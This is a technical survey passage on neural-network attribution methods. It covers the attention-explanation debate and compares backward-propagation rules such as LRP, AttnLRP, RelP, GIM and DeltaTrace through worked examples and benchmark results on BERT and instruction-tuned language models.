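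Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output after deleting the word, and found no consistent correlation. They then kept the trained model but replaced its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output nearly the same. They often found such weights. In one example, the text said that John and Sandra had both travelled to the garden, and the question was where Sandra was. The original weights favoured "garden" in Sandra's sentence, but the answer hardly changed when the altered weights favoured "garden" in John's. The null-space argument may explain this, since moving weight between two occurrences of a word has little effect on the sum if their values are similar.

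Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, and that a collection of such edits is not a model. They first discarded every dataset on which a model with fixed, uniform weights did about as well, since attention that a task does not need can hardly explain the result. They then trained a complete network on the whole dataset to give similar predictions with different attention. It found alternative weights, but these were closer to the originals than the per-example ones were. The original weights were also more useful to a second, simpler network that used them to average the words of a text, which suggests that training had put real information into them.

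Jain and Wallace had shown that a prediction need not depend on the words that attention highlights, and that the output on one example does not determine the attention weights behind it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention is not the only correct account of a prediction. They established that attention weights can vary much more when chosen separately for each example than when a single trained model must produce them all, so the earlier experiment could not show that attention explains nothing.

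Later work did not settle the matter. Chaszczewicz reports that Serrano and Smith found it easier to flip a model's decision by removing the inputs with high gradients than those with high attention weights. Vashishth and colleagues objected that all of these studies had used one type of language task, and they reported that attention was more informative in other types. In 2021 Neely and colleagues questioned the correlation test, because disagreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are close to the truth. They compared a range of attribution methods and found little agreement among them.

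## Rules for passing credit backward through a network

Attribution methods can give different results for the same model and input because they use different arithmetic to pass credit back through each sum, product, softmax and normaliser.

In most of these methods, the credit of an activation $a$ has the form $a\rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ comes from the layers above (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Gradient times input uses the ordinary gradient as $\rho$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods dating from 2015, computes $\rho$ by other rules, and its credit is called "relevance". The main aim of LRP is conservation, meaning that the credits at each layer should add up to the output being explained.

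Analysts usually implement such a backward pass by marking factors as constant, rather than programming it from scratch. The software then ignores a marked factor's derivative but leaves its forward value unchanged. Many of the rules are choices of which factors to mark.

### Sums and activation functions

Suppose a neuron adds contributions of 6 and −4 to get 2, and the analyst wants to divide a credit of 2 between them. Gradient times input gives 6 and −4. Removing either contribution changes the sum by that amount, so addition is the least disputed case. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a linear network LRP gives the same scores as leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when one input is removed.

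Even here, LRP has several rules. The $\varepsilon$-rule gives a contribution $z_i$ the credit

$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_k z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_k z_k)}\,R,$$

where $R$ is the credit to divide and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the credits are again 6 and −4. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they are 4.8 and −3.2, and the stabiliser absorbs the missing 0.4. The $\alpha\beta$-rule, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) analyses, divides positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by $\alpha$ and $-\beta$. It conserves credit if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $(\alpha, \beta)$ to (1, 0) gives the two contributions credits of 2 and 0, and (2, 1) gives 4 and −2.

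A smooth activation function adds another choice. Many current models use SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. At $x = -2$ the output is −0.238. SiLU has a minimum near $x = -1.28$ and rises towards zero further left, so its slope at −2 is negative, about −0.091. Gradient times input therefore gives a credit of +0.18 to an input whose output is negative. The identity rule treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant and gives −0.238, the whole output. This is also the change in output when the input moves from 0 to −2, since SiLU returns 0 at 0. The gradient describes small changes around −2, and its sign is correct for those.

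### Products

At (2, 3, 4), the product $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ is 24. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 x_3 = 12$, and multiplying it by $x_1 = 2$ gives 24. The other two inputs also get 24 each, for a total of 72.

LRP usually splits credit equally between the two factors of each multiplication. Suppose the output $x_1 x_2 x_3$ has a credit of 24. If the network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12 and the other 12 is split between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which get 6 each. If it computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. You et al. use this example to show that the credits of $x_1$ and $x_3$ swap even though the function is the same.

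Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a reference to the input, treats the three inputs alike. Starting from zero, the inputs at a fraction $t$ of the way are $tx_1$, $tx_2$ and $tx_3$, so

$$\text{credit of } x_1 = x_1 \int_0^1 (t x_2)(t x_3)\,dt = 24\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = 8,$$

and the calculation for $x_2$ and $x_3$ is identical.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
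|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Effect of setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Halving, $x_1x_2$ first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, $x_2x_3$ first | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The total of 72 follows from how the output grows. If multiplying all inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then differentiating $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

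$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

A sum without a constant term has $k = 1$, so its credits add up to the output. A product of two factors has $k = 2$, so halving restores the total, and a product of three has $k = 3$. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes the general version of the halving rule, which divides the gradient by the number of factors. Under this rule, a network that multiplied all three inputs in a single operation would give them 8 each, a third answer for the same function.

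Conservation does not determine which of these answers to use, because (6, 6, 12), (12, 6, 6) and (8, 8, 8) all add up to 24. It can also prevent the credits from predicting what happens when an input is removed. Removing any one input lowers the output by 24, so credits that matched all three removals would total 72 instead of 24.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, reach an equal split from a comparison of two runs. If the factors of a product change from $a_0$ and $b_0$ to $a_1$ and $b_1$, the product changes by

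$$\Delta(ab) = b_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The last term exists only because both factors changed, and DeltaTrace gives half of it to each. For example, if $a$ rises from 2 to 3 and $b$ from 1 to 4, the product rises by 10, of which $a$ gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and $b$ gets 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. When the reference is zero, only the last term is left, so the rule reduces to halving. It also gives (6, 6, 12) or (12, 6, 6) for the product of three factors, depending on which pair the network multiplies first.

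### Implementation invariance

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always assigns the same credits to the inputs of two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this requirement in 2017 along with integrated gradients. The input gradient has this property, so gradient times input and integrated gradients do too. Leave-one-out also has it because it uses only the network's outputs.

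LRP can assign different credits to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan et al. found this in a pair of networks that arrange their relu operations differently. You et al. later extended the objection to the halving rule for multiplication. The objection applies to every method that halves credit at products, and to DeltaTrace's rule for pairs of factors.

Unlike regrouping a multiplication, a gauge change alters the weights and keeps the sequence of operations. A backward rule can depend on the grouping without depending on the gauge. In the relu network from the opening section, with output 12, the LRP rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the neuron a credit of 12 in every gauge. A nonzero stabiliser $\varepsilon$ makes the result depend slightly on the gauge. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a neuron whose summed input is 2 passes back 2/2.5 = 80% of its credit, but doubling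 its incoming weights raises this to 4/4.5 = 89%. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, which *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses in its rule for activation functions, makes such differences negligible except where the sum is close to zero.

Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently have a more serious problem inside attention heads. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −4 to one coordinate of a query. Multiplying that coordinate by −1 in both the query and the key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged, but the contributions become −6 and 4. (With RoPE, the analyst has to flip the signs of both coordinates of a rotating pair.) The $\alpha\beta$-rule with (1, 0) assigns all the credit to the first input before the change and to the second after it. The rule was designed for relu neurons, which allow only positive rescaling, and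 it becomes gauge-dependent when an analyst applies it to queries and keys.

An analyst could defend dependence on the implementation as part of explaining a mechanism, since a real network does multiply in some particular order, but this defence is weaker when software can choose the order for speed. Linear attention allows that choice. It leaves out the softmax, so a head can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. Halving gives the values half of the credit under the first order and a quarter under the second, where they share half with the keys. You et al. trained small linear-attention models on images of handwritten digits and found that the input credits differed between the two orders, so switching to a faster program would change the explanation of a prediction.

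The softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping in standard attention. You et al. suggest, but do not prove, that standard attention may still violate invariance in other ways.

### Softmax

Write $\alpha_j$ for the attention weights of one position and $s_j$ for its scaled scores. The derivative of softmax is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_j(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_k),$$

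where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. If the projected values $v_j$ are single numbers and the head's output is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the gradient with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j (v_j - o).$$

Raising a token's score therefore changes the head's output only if that token's value differs from the average the head already produces. With weights (0.5, 0.5) and two values of 1, the output is 1 and both score gradients are 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. If the analyst treats the attention weights as constants and passes credit only through the values, each token gets a credit of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

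The zeros are for the attention scores and the halves are for the values. The ordinary gradient also passes 0.5 to each value, and its zeros mean that the choice between these two tokens made no difference to the output. The two rules give a token different totals when the values differ. For example, with values of 1 and 3 and equal weights, the output is 2 and the score gradients are −0.5 and 0.5. The ordinary gradient passes this credit back to whatever produced the queries and keys, while the fixed-attention rule passes none.

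Edin and colleagues argue that the zero gradient can hide an important score. They add a third token with a value of 0 and a weight close to 0. Deleting either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because softmax moves the weight to the other token with the same value. Deleting both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. They call this attention self-repair. It affects interventions as well as gradients, since deleting one score at a time also has no effect.

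GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, first dividing the scores by $T = 2$. For scores of 4, 4 and 0, the ordinary softmax weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient at the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the gradient is 0.015, more than three times as large. The gradient grows because the third token gets more weight. If only the first two tokens existed, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

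Another rule, AttnLRP, gives half of the output's credit to the attention weights and half to the values. It then multiplies each score by its gradient to pass the weights' half back through softmax. Take the values 1 and 3 with equal weights again. The output of 2 sends 0.25 and 0.75 to the two weights, a total of 1, and the scores receive

$$s_1(0.25 - 0.5 \times 1) = -0.25\,s_1, \qquad s_2(0.75 - 0.5 \times 1) = 0.25\,s_2.$$

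The scores get no credit if both are 0, and they get −2.5 and 2.5 if both are 10. The total is 0 in both cases, although the weights had a credit of 1 to pass on.

You and colleagues write that the AttnLRP rules conserve credit locally. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, treat softmax the same way but call the treatment non-conservative. The arithmetic in the example supports Jantsch and colleagues. It also shows that the credit assigned to an individual score depends on any constant added to all the scores, even though softmax cancels that constant. In a model without RoPE, a key bias can add such a constant. Once the credit has passed through the queries and keys to their inputs, it no longer depends on the constant, provided that the bias keeps its own share.

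You et al. raise two further objections to passing credit through softmax. First, a head with all scores at zero still attends to every token equally, so part of its output reflects a default rather than the input. Second, the derivative describes only small changes, but removing a token can change a score by a large amount. For example, if the scores are 2 and 0, the weight on the first token is 0.88, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105. Compared with a reference in which both scores are 0, the slope gives a predicted rise of 2 × 0.105 = 0.21, but the actual rise is 0.38. DeltaTrace instead uses the average slope between the two runs, here 0.19, which recovers the full 0.38.

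### Normalisers

Let the residual stream be $h = (3, 4)$, with a length of 5. A simplified normaliser scales it to unit length, giving (0.6, 0.8), and the next layer reads the first coordinate, so $w = (1, 0)$ and $y = 0.6$. If the analyst treats the length as a constant, the credits are 3/5 = 0.6 and 0. The full gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h} = \frac{w}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{(w \cdot h)\,h}{\lVert h \rVert^3} = (0.2 - 0.072,\; -0.096) = (0.128,\; -0.096),$$

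and multiplying by $h$ gives 0.384 and −0.384.

These credits must sum to zero because doubling $h$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged. The normaliser therefore has $k = 0$ in the formula for products, which gives $\sum_i h_i\,\partial y/\partial h_i = 0 \times y = 0$. Dividing the credits by a fixed number can correct the total for a product, but it can't change a total of 0 into 0.6. LRP methods instead treat the scale as a constant, which makes the operation linear and restores $k = 1$. Jafari and colleagues call the loss of credit they want to avoid "relevance collapse".

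The same cancellation applies to a whole language model at its final normaliser, apart from the small constant that prevents division by zero and any learned shift. If an analyst multiplies the embedding and the output of every head and MLP by the full gradient of a logit at that point, the credits add up to almost zero, whatever the logit is. A positive credit there means that the component pushed the direction of the stream towards that token more than the stream as a whole did, not that it supplied a share of the logit.

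| Measure | First coordinate (3) | Second coordinate (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Full gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Effect of the coordinate's presence | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

For the last row, setting the first coordinate to zero lowers $y$ from 0.6 to 0, and setting the second to zero raises it to 1. Holding the length fixed gives the exact effect of the first removal but misses the effect of the second. The next layer does not use the second coordinate directly, but that coordinate makes the vector longer, which shrinks the first coordinate's contribution to $y$. The full gradient comes close to the effect of the second removal but underestimates the effect of the first.

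Holding the length constant also requires the computation to contain a length. For positive $h_1$, a network could produce the same output by evaluating $1/\sqrt{1 + (h_2/h_1)^2}$, without ever computing the length of $h$. Fixing an internal quantity is therefore another way to lose implementation invariance. Real transformers have clearly marked normalisers, so the problem seldom arises in practice.

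### What each method does at each operation

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules of several methods side by side. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP; Ali and colleagues, 2022) introduced the rules that treat the attention weights and the normaliser scale as constants. AttnLRP followed in 2024. RelP combines the two CP-LRP rules with the identity rule and halving. RelP+QK, a variant by Arora and colleagues, restores ordinary gradients through attention.

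| Method | Attention | Gated products in the MLP | Activation function | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Ordinary derivative through queries, keys and values | Ordinary derivative | Ordinary slope | Ordinary derivative |
| CP-LRP | Constant weights, credit through values only | No special rule | No special rule | Constant scale |
| AttnLRP | Halving at both products, ordinary softmax derivative | Halving | Identity rule | Constant scale |
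| RelP | Constant weights, credit through values only | Halving | Identity rule | Constant scale |
| RelP+QK | Ordinary derivative through queries, keys and values | Halving | Identity rule | Constant scale |
| GIM | Halving at both products, softmax derivative at temperature 2 | Halving | Ordinary slope | Constant scale |
| DeltaTrace | Averages of two runs at both products, softmax slope between the runs | Averages of two runs | Slope between the runs | Slope between the runs |
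| Attribution graphs | Constant weights | Features replace the MLP | Each feature is a separate node | Constant scale |

Arora and colleagues note that RelP+QK does not conserve credit. With constant attention weights, a head is linear in its values, so their credits sum to the head's output. With ordinary gradients, the values still receive credit for the whole output, and the queries and keys receive additional credit.

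Papers use the name "RelP" for different rules. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* cites Jafari and colleagues for RelP but uses ordinary backpropagation through attention, so its treatment of attention matches RelP+QK. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the original and holds attention constant. Two papers could therefore report different RelP scores for a component that feeds a head's keys, because only one of the rules passes credit through the keys. Jafari and colleagues also allow several rules for linear layers, including the $\varepsilon$-rule and a rule that favours positive contributions.

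*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes RelP as an ordinary gradient through a replacement model with the same forward values as the real one but a different backward pass. The attribution graphs in Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing go further by also replacing the MLPs with features from separately trained networks that imitate the MLPs' outputs. The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, each input token, each logit of interest and each error in reconstructing an MLP's output. An edge gives one node's contribution to the input of a later node, calculated with the attention weights and normaliser scales fixed at their values on that prompt.

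Because everything between two nodes is then linear, the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from biases. An edge can show that a head carried information from one token to another and that a later feature used it, but not why the head attended to that token, because the graph takes the attention weights as given. The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues address this by expanding the attention scores themselves. The graph also omits influence through the fixed normaliser. A component that makes the stream longer weakens every other component's contribution, as the second coordinate does in (3, 4), but no edge represents this effect.

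Jantsch and colleagues' method turns these choices into adjustable weights. It divides a head's credit among the query, key and value paths using weights $\mu_Q$, $\mu_K$ and $\mu_V$, which must sum to one, and divides a gated MLP's credit between its two branches using another pair. Setting $\mu_V = 1$ sends all the head's credit through its values, as CP-LRP does. The weights $\mu_Q = \mu_K = 1/4$ and $\mu_V = 1/2$ correspond to AttnLRP's successive halving.

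### The reference input

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual references: all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or an input chosen for the type of data, such as a blurred image. Gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the input's whole value.

For $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), integrated gradients from zero gave 8 to each input. With a reference of (1, 1, 1), the credits are 5.5, 8 and 9.5, which add up to 23, the rise in output from 1 to 24. $x_3$ now gets about 1.7 times the credit of $x_1$ because it is furthest from its reference.

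The analyst also chooses the path from the reference to the input. If all three inputs start at zero and the analyst raises $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ and then $x_3$, the output stays at zero until the last step, so $x_3$ gets credit for the entire 24. The straight path changes all the inputs together, so it favours none of them through the order of the changes, but Sarpong and Commey mention several alternatives in use.

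Applying integrated gradients to an internal activation is harder, because the activation may not move in a straight line when the input does. Suppose $h = x^2$ and $y = h^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 16, all of it through $h$. One common formula multiplies the total change in $h$, which is 4, by the average gradient along the path, 8/3, giving 10.7. Conductance, which Arora and colleagues call the correct version, multiplies each small change in $h$ by the gradient at that step and sums the results, giving the full 16. They report that the two versions agree closely on the language models they tested.

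Patching methods take their reference from a second prompt. In activation patching, the analyst copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by a gradient, and RelP replaces the gradient with its own coefficient. The estimate depends on which run the gradient is taken from. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, the outputs differ by 8, but the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4 using the gradient at 1 and 6 × 2 = 12 using the gradient at 3. Jafari and colleagues take the coefficient from the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it from the altered one, which corresponds to patching in the opposite direction.

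The choice of prompt also determines which components can receive credit. Jafari and colleagues use sentences about two people and swap their names. A component with the same activation in both runs gets no credit, even if the model depends on it to complete the sentence. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a version of RelP without a second prompt, which multiplies the full activation by its gradient and can give credit to such components. DeltaTrace replaces the tokens under study with end-of-text tokens, so its credits explain the effect of having the original tokens instead of those replacements. Edin and colleagues use the space token as the baseline when attributing to inputs, and a layer's average activation when attributing to components.

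Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that shows how an unnoticed reference can alter the result. The analyst adds a constant to the inputs and changes the first layer's bias to cancel it, so the output stays the same for every example. An attribution that describes the prediction should also stay the same. For example, $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 10 at (3, 4), and gradient times input gives credits of 6 and 4. If the analyst adds 5 to every value of the second input and subtracts 5 in the bias, the input becomes (3, 9) and the output is still 6 + 9 − 5 = 10, but the credits become 6 and 9. The second input now gets more credit than the first, although only its encoding has changed.

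The plain gradient passes this test because it is (2, 1) in both versions. Integrated gradients from zero fails because zero in the new encoding corresponds to −5 in the old one. It passes if the reference shifts with the data, from (0, 0) to (0, 5), which restores the credits of 6 and 4. The test therefore detects references tied to the encoding, but it doesn't show which reference is right. For images, black may be 0 in one file format and −1 in another, so an analyst who wants a comparison with black has to specify black as the reference.

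Language models have a similar freedom in their weights. In a model with learned position embeddings and a separate unembedding matrix, an analyst can add any constant vector to all token embeddings and subtract it from all position embeddings. The residual stream stays the same everywhere, so this is a true gauge change, but the token embedding times its gradient changes. Multiplying the gradient by the sum of the token and position embeddings instead gives a result that stays the same.

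### Whether each rule answers its own question

Sarpong and Commey maintain that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that a result has meaning only relative to the value function, reference, path and rules used to produce it. On this view, two methods can give different results without contradicting each other. For example, the ordinary gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, while integrated gradients divides the difference between the output and its value at a reference among the inputs. *Playing the Network Backward* makes a similar point about holding attention weights constant, which explains the network conditional on the attention pattern it actually had.

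This defence is convincing when someone can state the question without mentioning the rule, and an experiment could answer it. Holding attention and normaliser scales constant meets this standard. The question is what each component contributed, given where the heads attended and how the stream was scaled. To answer it, the analyst can run the model with those quantities pinned to their recorded values, remove a component and measure the output. In the normaliser example, removing the first coordinate while keeping the length at 5 lowers $y$ by 0.6, and removing the second changes nothing, which matches the credits of 0.6 and 0. In a deep network the question remains clear, but the match is exact only if the analyst also pins the activation functions and gates.

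Halving is harder to defend, although its results have a precise interpretation when the baseline is zero. If the analyst switches on the inputs one at a time, the last one gets all 24, because the product is zero until then. Averaging over all six orders gives 8 each. Averaging over only the four orders in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are adjacent gives 6, 6 and 12, which is the halving result. The halving rule therefore measures credit with certain inputs treated as a pair, and its results are only as meaningful as that pairing. The architecture of a gated MLP makes the two factors clear, but in linear attention the program can multiply in either order, so what the rule measures depends on the program.

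The defence is even harder to sustain for free weights such as Jantsch and colleagues' $\mu_Q$, $\mu_K$ and $\mu_V$. If an analyst tunes them until the credits do well on a benchmark, the benchmark determines which question the credits answer, and the split between queries, keys and values has no meaning independent of that benchmark.

The defence fails when two rules are meant to predict the same thing. Jafari and colleagues present RelP as an approximation to activation patching, and You and colleagues judge rules by how well they match leave-one-out. Both standards can be measured, so a rule that predicts the intervention badly is a bad approximation, whatever other question it might answer. Theory doesn't guarantee in general that a rule will predict well, either. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated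 gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. A method is complete if its credits sum to the difference from the reference, and linear if its credits for a sum of models are the sums of its credits for each model.

The defence also fails when a conclusion goes beyond the question. A zero gradient at an attention score is evidence that a small change in that score would not matter, but not that the head could do without both tokens it attends to. Credits computed with attention held constant cannot show that a component has no influence on where a head attends, because the rule sets that influence to zero before the calculation starts.

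*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* handles this by treating its RelP scores as hypotheses. The researchers use the scores to find neurons that may help the model match a verb to its subject, then intervene on those neurons to check whether they affect the prediction. The claim under test is that a neuron affects the model's choice of verb, so an intervention with no effect would count against that claim, whatever RelP measures.

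## How far results move when the backward rule is changed

To compare backward rules, researchers keep a trained model and its task fixed, compute credits under each rule and check how well the credits predict the effects of interventions. How much the results differ between rules depends heavily on the model, the task and the test.

### Holding attention constant in BERT

You et al. compared CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, with AttnLRP, which passes half of a head's credit back through them. They used two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer text classifier, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One version was for SST, a dataset of single sentences, and the other for IMDB, which has full reviews.

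They mainly tested the credits with leave-one-out, masking one token at a time and correlating the change in the predicted class's logit with the token's credit. A second test removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest credit down and once from the lowest up. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly the first time and slowly the second. The deletion gap is the difference between the two results, and a larger gap is better.

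| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP has more than double the correlation of AttnLRP but a slightly smaller deletion gap. On IMDB, the correlations are almost equal and CP-LRP has the larger gap. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error in AttnLRP. However, CP-LRP not only drops the path through the softmax but also gives the values all of a head's credit, where AttnLRP gives them half, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

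To find out where the choice matters, the team started from AttnLRP and held attention constant in only some of the layers.

| Layers with constant attention | SST correlation | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
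| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST most of the gain comes from the upper half of the network, and changing only that half works slightly better than changing every layer. Changing layer 10 alone raises the correlation to 0.32, the best result for any single layer. You et al. say the middle and later layers benefit most on both datasets, but for the correlation on IMDB this is true of the middle layers and not of the last two. Holding attention constant in layer 11 alone lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.21, and in layer 12 alone to 0.23. Yet both changes increase the deletion gap, to 6.55 and 6.53. An analyst choosing layers for IMDB by correlation would therefore pick the first nine, while one choosing by deletion gap would include the last ones.

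The paper reports these averages but not which tokens each rule ranked highest, and the correlations alone don't show whether the top tokens differed. If two sets of credits for a text correlate with leave-one-out at 0.22 and 0.52, they can correlate with each other at up to 0.95, so an analyst might highlight nearly the same words under both rules.

For the linear-attention networks on handwritten digits, the same paper measures how much AttnLRP's credits change with the order of multiplication. The credits under the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients is implementation invariant, so its credits don't depend on the order, but they still predicted removals badly: their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

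### Adjusting the softmax gradient

Edin and colleagues keep the path through the softmax and try to repair it. Their method, GIM, modifies gradient times input by raising the softmax temperature in the backward pass, holding the normaliser scale constant, and halving the gradient at products. They tested it on seven instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using six datasets that covered question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech.

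The team measured faithfulness with two metrics. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in the output as the analyst removes the top-ranked items cumulatively, and sufficiency is the same average when the analyst removes the lowest-ranked items first. A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The paper reports that GIM was more faithful than the other gradient-based methods tested, including integrated gradients, AttnLRP and a rule that holds attention and the normaliser constant.

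Edin and colleagues also report that each of the three changes had a significant positive effect. They added the changes to gradient times input one after another, so the gain credited to each depends on which changes were already in place. They describe halving as essential for making the other changes effective in practice. If so, the gain can't be divided uniquely among the three changes, just as a product can't be divided uniquely among its factors.

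The team chose the backward temperature of 2 using the same metrics that were later used to test it, based on results for Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets. The test is therefore not independent of the choice for that model and those datasets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in the output, not which tokens or components rank highest, so a better score does not show that an analyst would name different ones.

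### The MIB circuit benchmark

Arora and colleagues ran GIM and several other rules on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests whether a method can find the components a model needs for a task. Each example pairs a prompt with an altered prompt that has a different answer. The analyst ranks the attention heads and MLP blocks, keeps the top share, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the altered prompt. The analyst then divides the remaining logit difference between the two answers by the intact model's logit difference. The benchmark's main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this ratio against the share kept, from 0.1% to 100%.

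A random ranking scores about 0.25. It typically recovers nothing with half of the components or fewer and everything with all of them, and the area under the straight line between those two points is 0.25. A score above 1 requires a partial circuit with a larger logit difference than the whole model, which can happen, for instance, when the circuit leaves out components that lower that difference.

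The table shows validation scores for six rules. In the names task, the model completes a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions. "Plain" is attribution patching with the ordinary gradient at the original prompt. RelP+Shapley uses the same rules as AttnLRP except at the softmax, where it redistributes credit according to the attention weights and is designed to conserve the total.

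| Task and model | Plain | RelP | RelP+QK | RelP+Shapley | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.43 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| Addition, Llama | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
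| Subtraction, Llama | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ARC easy, Gemma | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.57 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
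| Average | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

The ranking of the rules varies from row to row. RelP+QK has a higher average than RelP, but RelP does better in eight of the twelve rows. On the names task, RelP+QK is far ahead of RelP with GPT-2 but far behind it with Llama, so an analyst who tested only one of these models would choose the wrong rule for the other. AttnLRP and GIM are steadier, since neither falls more than 0.14 behind the best rule in any row.

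Some pairs of columns differ in only one rule, so comparing them is more informative than the overall order. AttnLRP adds halving to RelP+QK at the two products inside attention. This raises the average from 0.85 to 1.32, but it makes little difference on four or five tasks and slightly lowers the score on three. AttnLRP and RelP+Shapley differ only in their softmax rule, and the version designed to conserve credit does worse in every row. Conservation therefore can't be what makes a rule find good circuits.

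GIM differs from AttnLRP in its backward temperature and in using the ordinary derivative for activation functions. Their scores differ by at most 0.04 in ten rows. The temperature adjustment may help in the tests that Edin and colleagues designed, but GIM's changes hardly improve on AttnLRP on this benchmark.

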